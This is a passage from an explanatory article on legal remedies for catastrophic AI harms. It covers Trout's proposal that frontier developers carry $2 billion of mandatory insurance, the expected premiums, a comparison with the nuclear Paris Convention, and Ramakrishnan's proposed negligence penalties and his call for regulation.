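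Trout's remedy is to make a few frontier developers each buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would be unlikely to challenge the parent's decisions. He would encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer, and threaten to make commercial insurers create a pool if the developers refused. He still favours the strict liability he proposed in 2024, partly because a single insurer under a negligence rule could profit by keeping the industry's safety standards low.

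Premiums could matter more than they do for reactors. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and a discount of 10% to 17% for adopting the $20 million safeguard would cover its cost. But Trout expects commercial insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so nobody knows what a $2 billion policy would cost.

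Insurers would also have to tell good safeguards from bad ones, and misuse makes this harder. Trout notes that better security at one company can push criminals towards another, so one customer's losses may fall without reducing the total. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but he says it did not fund the research.

Tran notes that international nuclear law supplements private insurance with public money. Under the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty, private insurance provides at least €700 million, national governments €500 million and the member states together €300 million.

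### Ramakrishnan's penalties and the need for regulation

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but suggests that legislatures consider four additions:

- **Hidden harm.** A developer that negligently injured someone would pay extra if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm.
- **No outside checks.** It would also pay extra if it had not hired independent experts to investigate that kind of risk.
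- **Personal liability.** After a catastrophe, directors and senior executives of a developer that had not hired such experts would have to pay damages themselves.
- **Missing safeguards.** A developer and its leaders would face penalties if the catastrophe might not have happened with a safeguard that a comparable company already used.

The first two would increase developers' liability for failing to learn about risks, whereas a recklessness standard protects developers who don't know about them. Personal liability could influence executives who expect to leave before the company pays, although no executive could cover billions of dollars in damages. The penalty for missing safeguards would push every developer to adopt a better method once one of them had, but it would not push them to adopt a safeguard that none had tried.

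Ramakrishnan doubts these changes would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says they are emerging. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and independent experts or officials to check their work before anyone is hurt.
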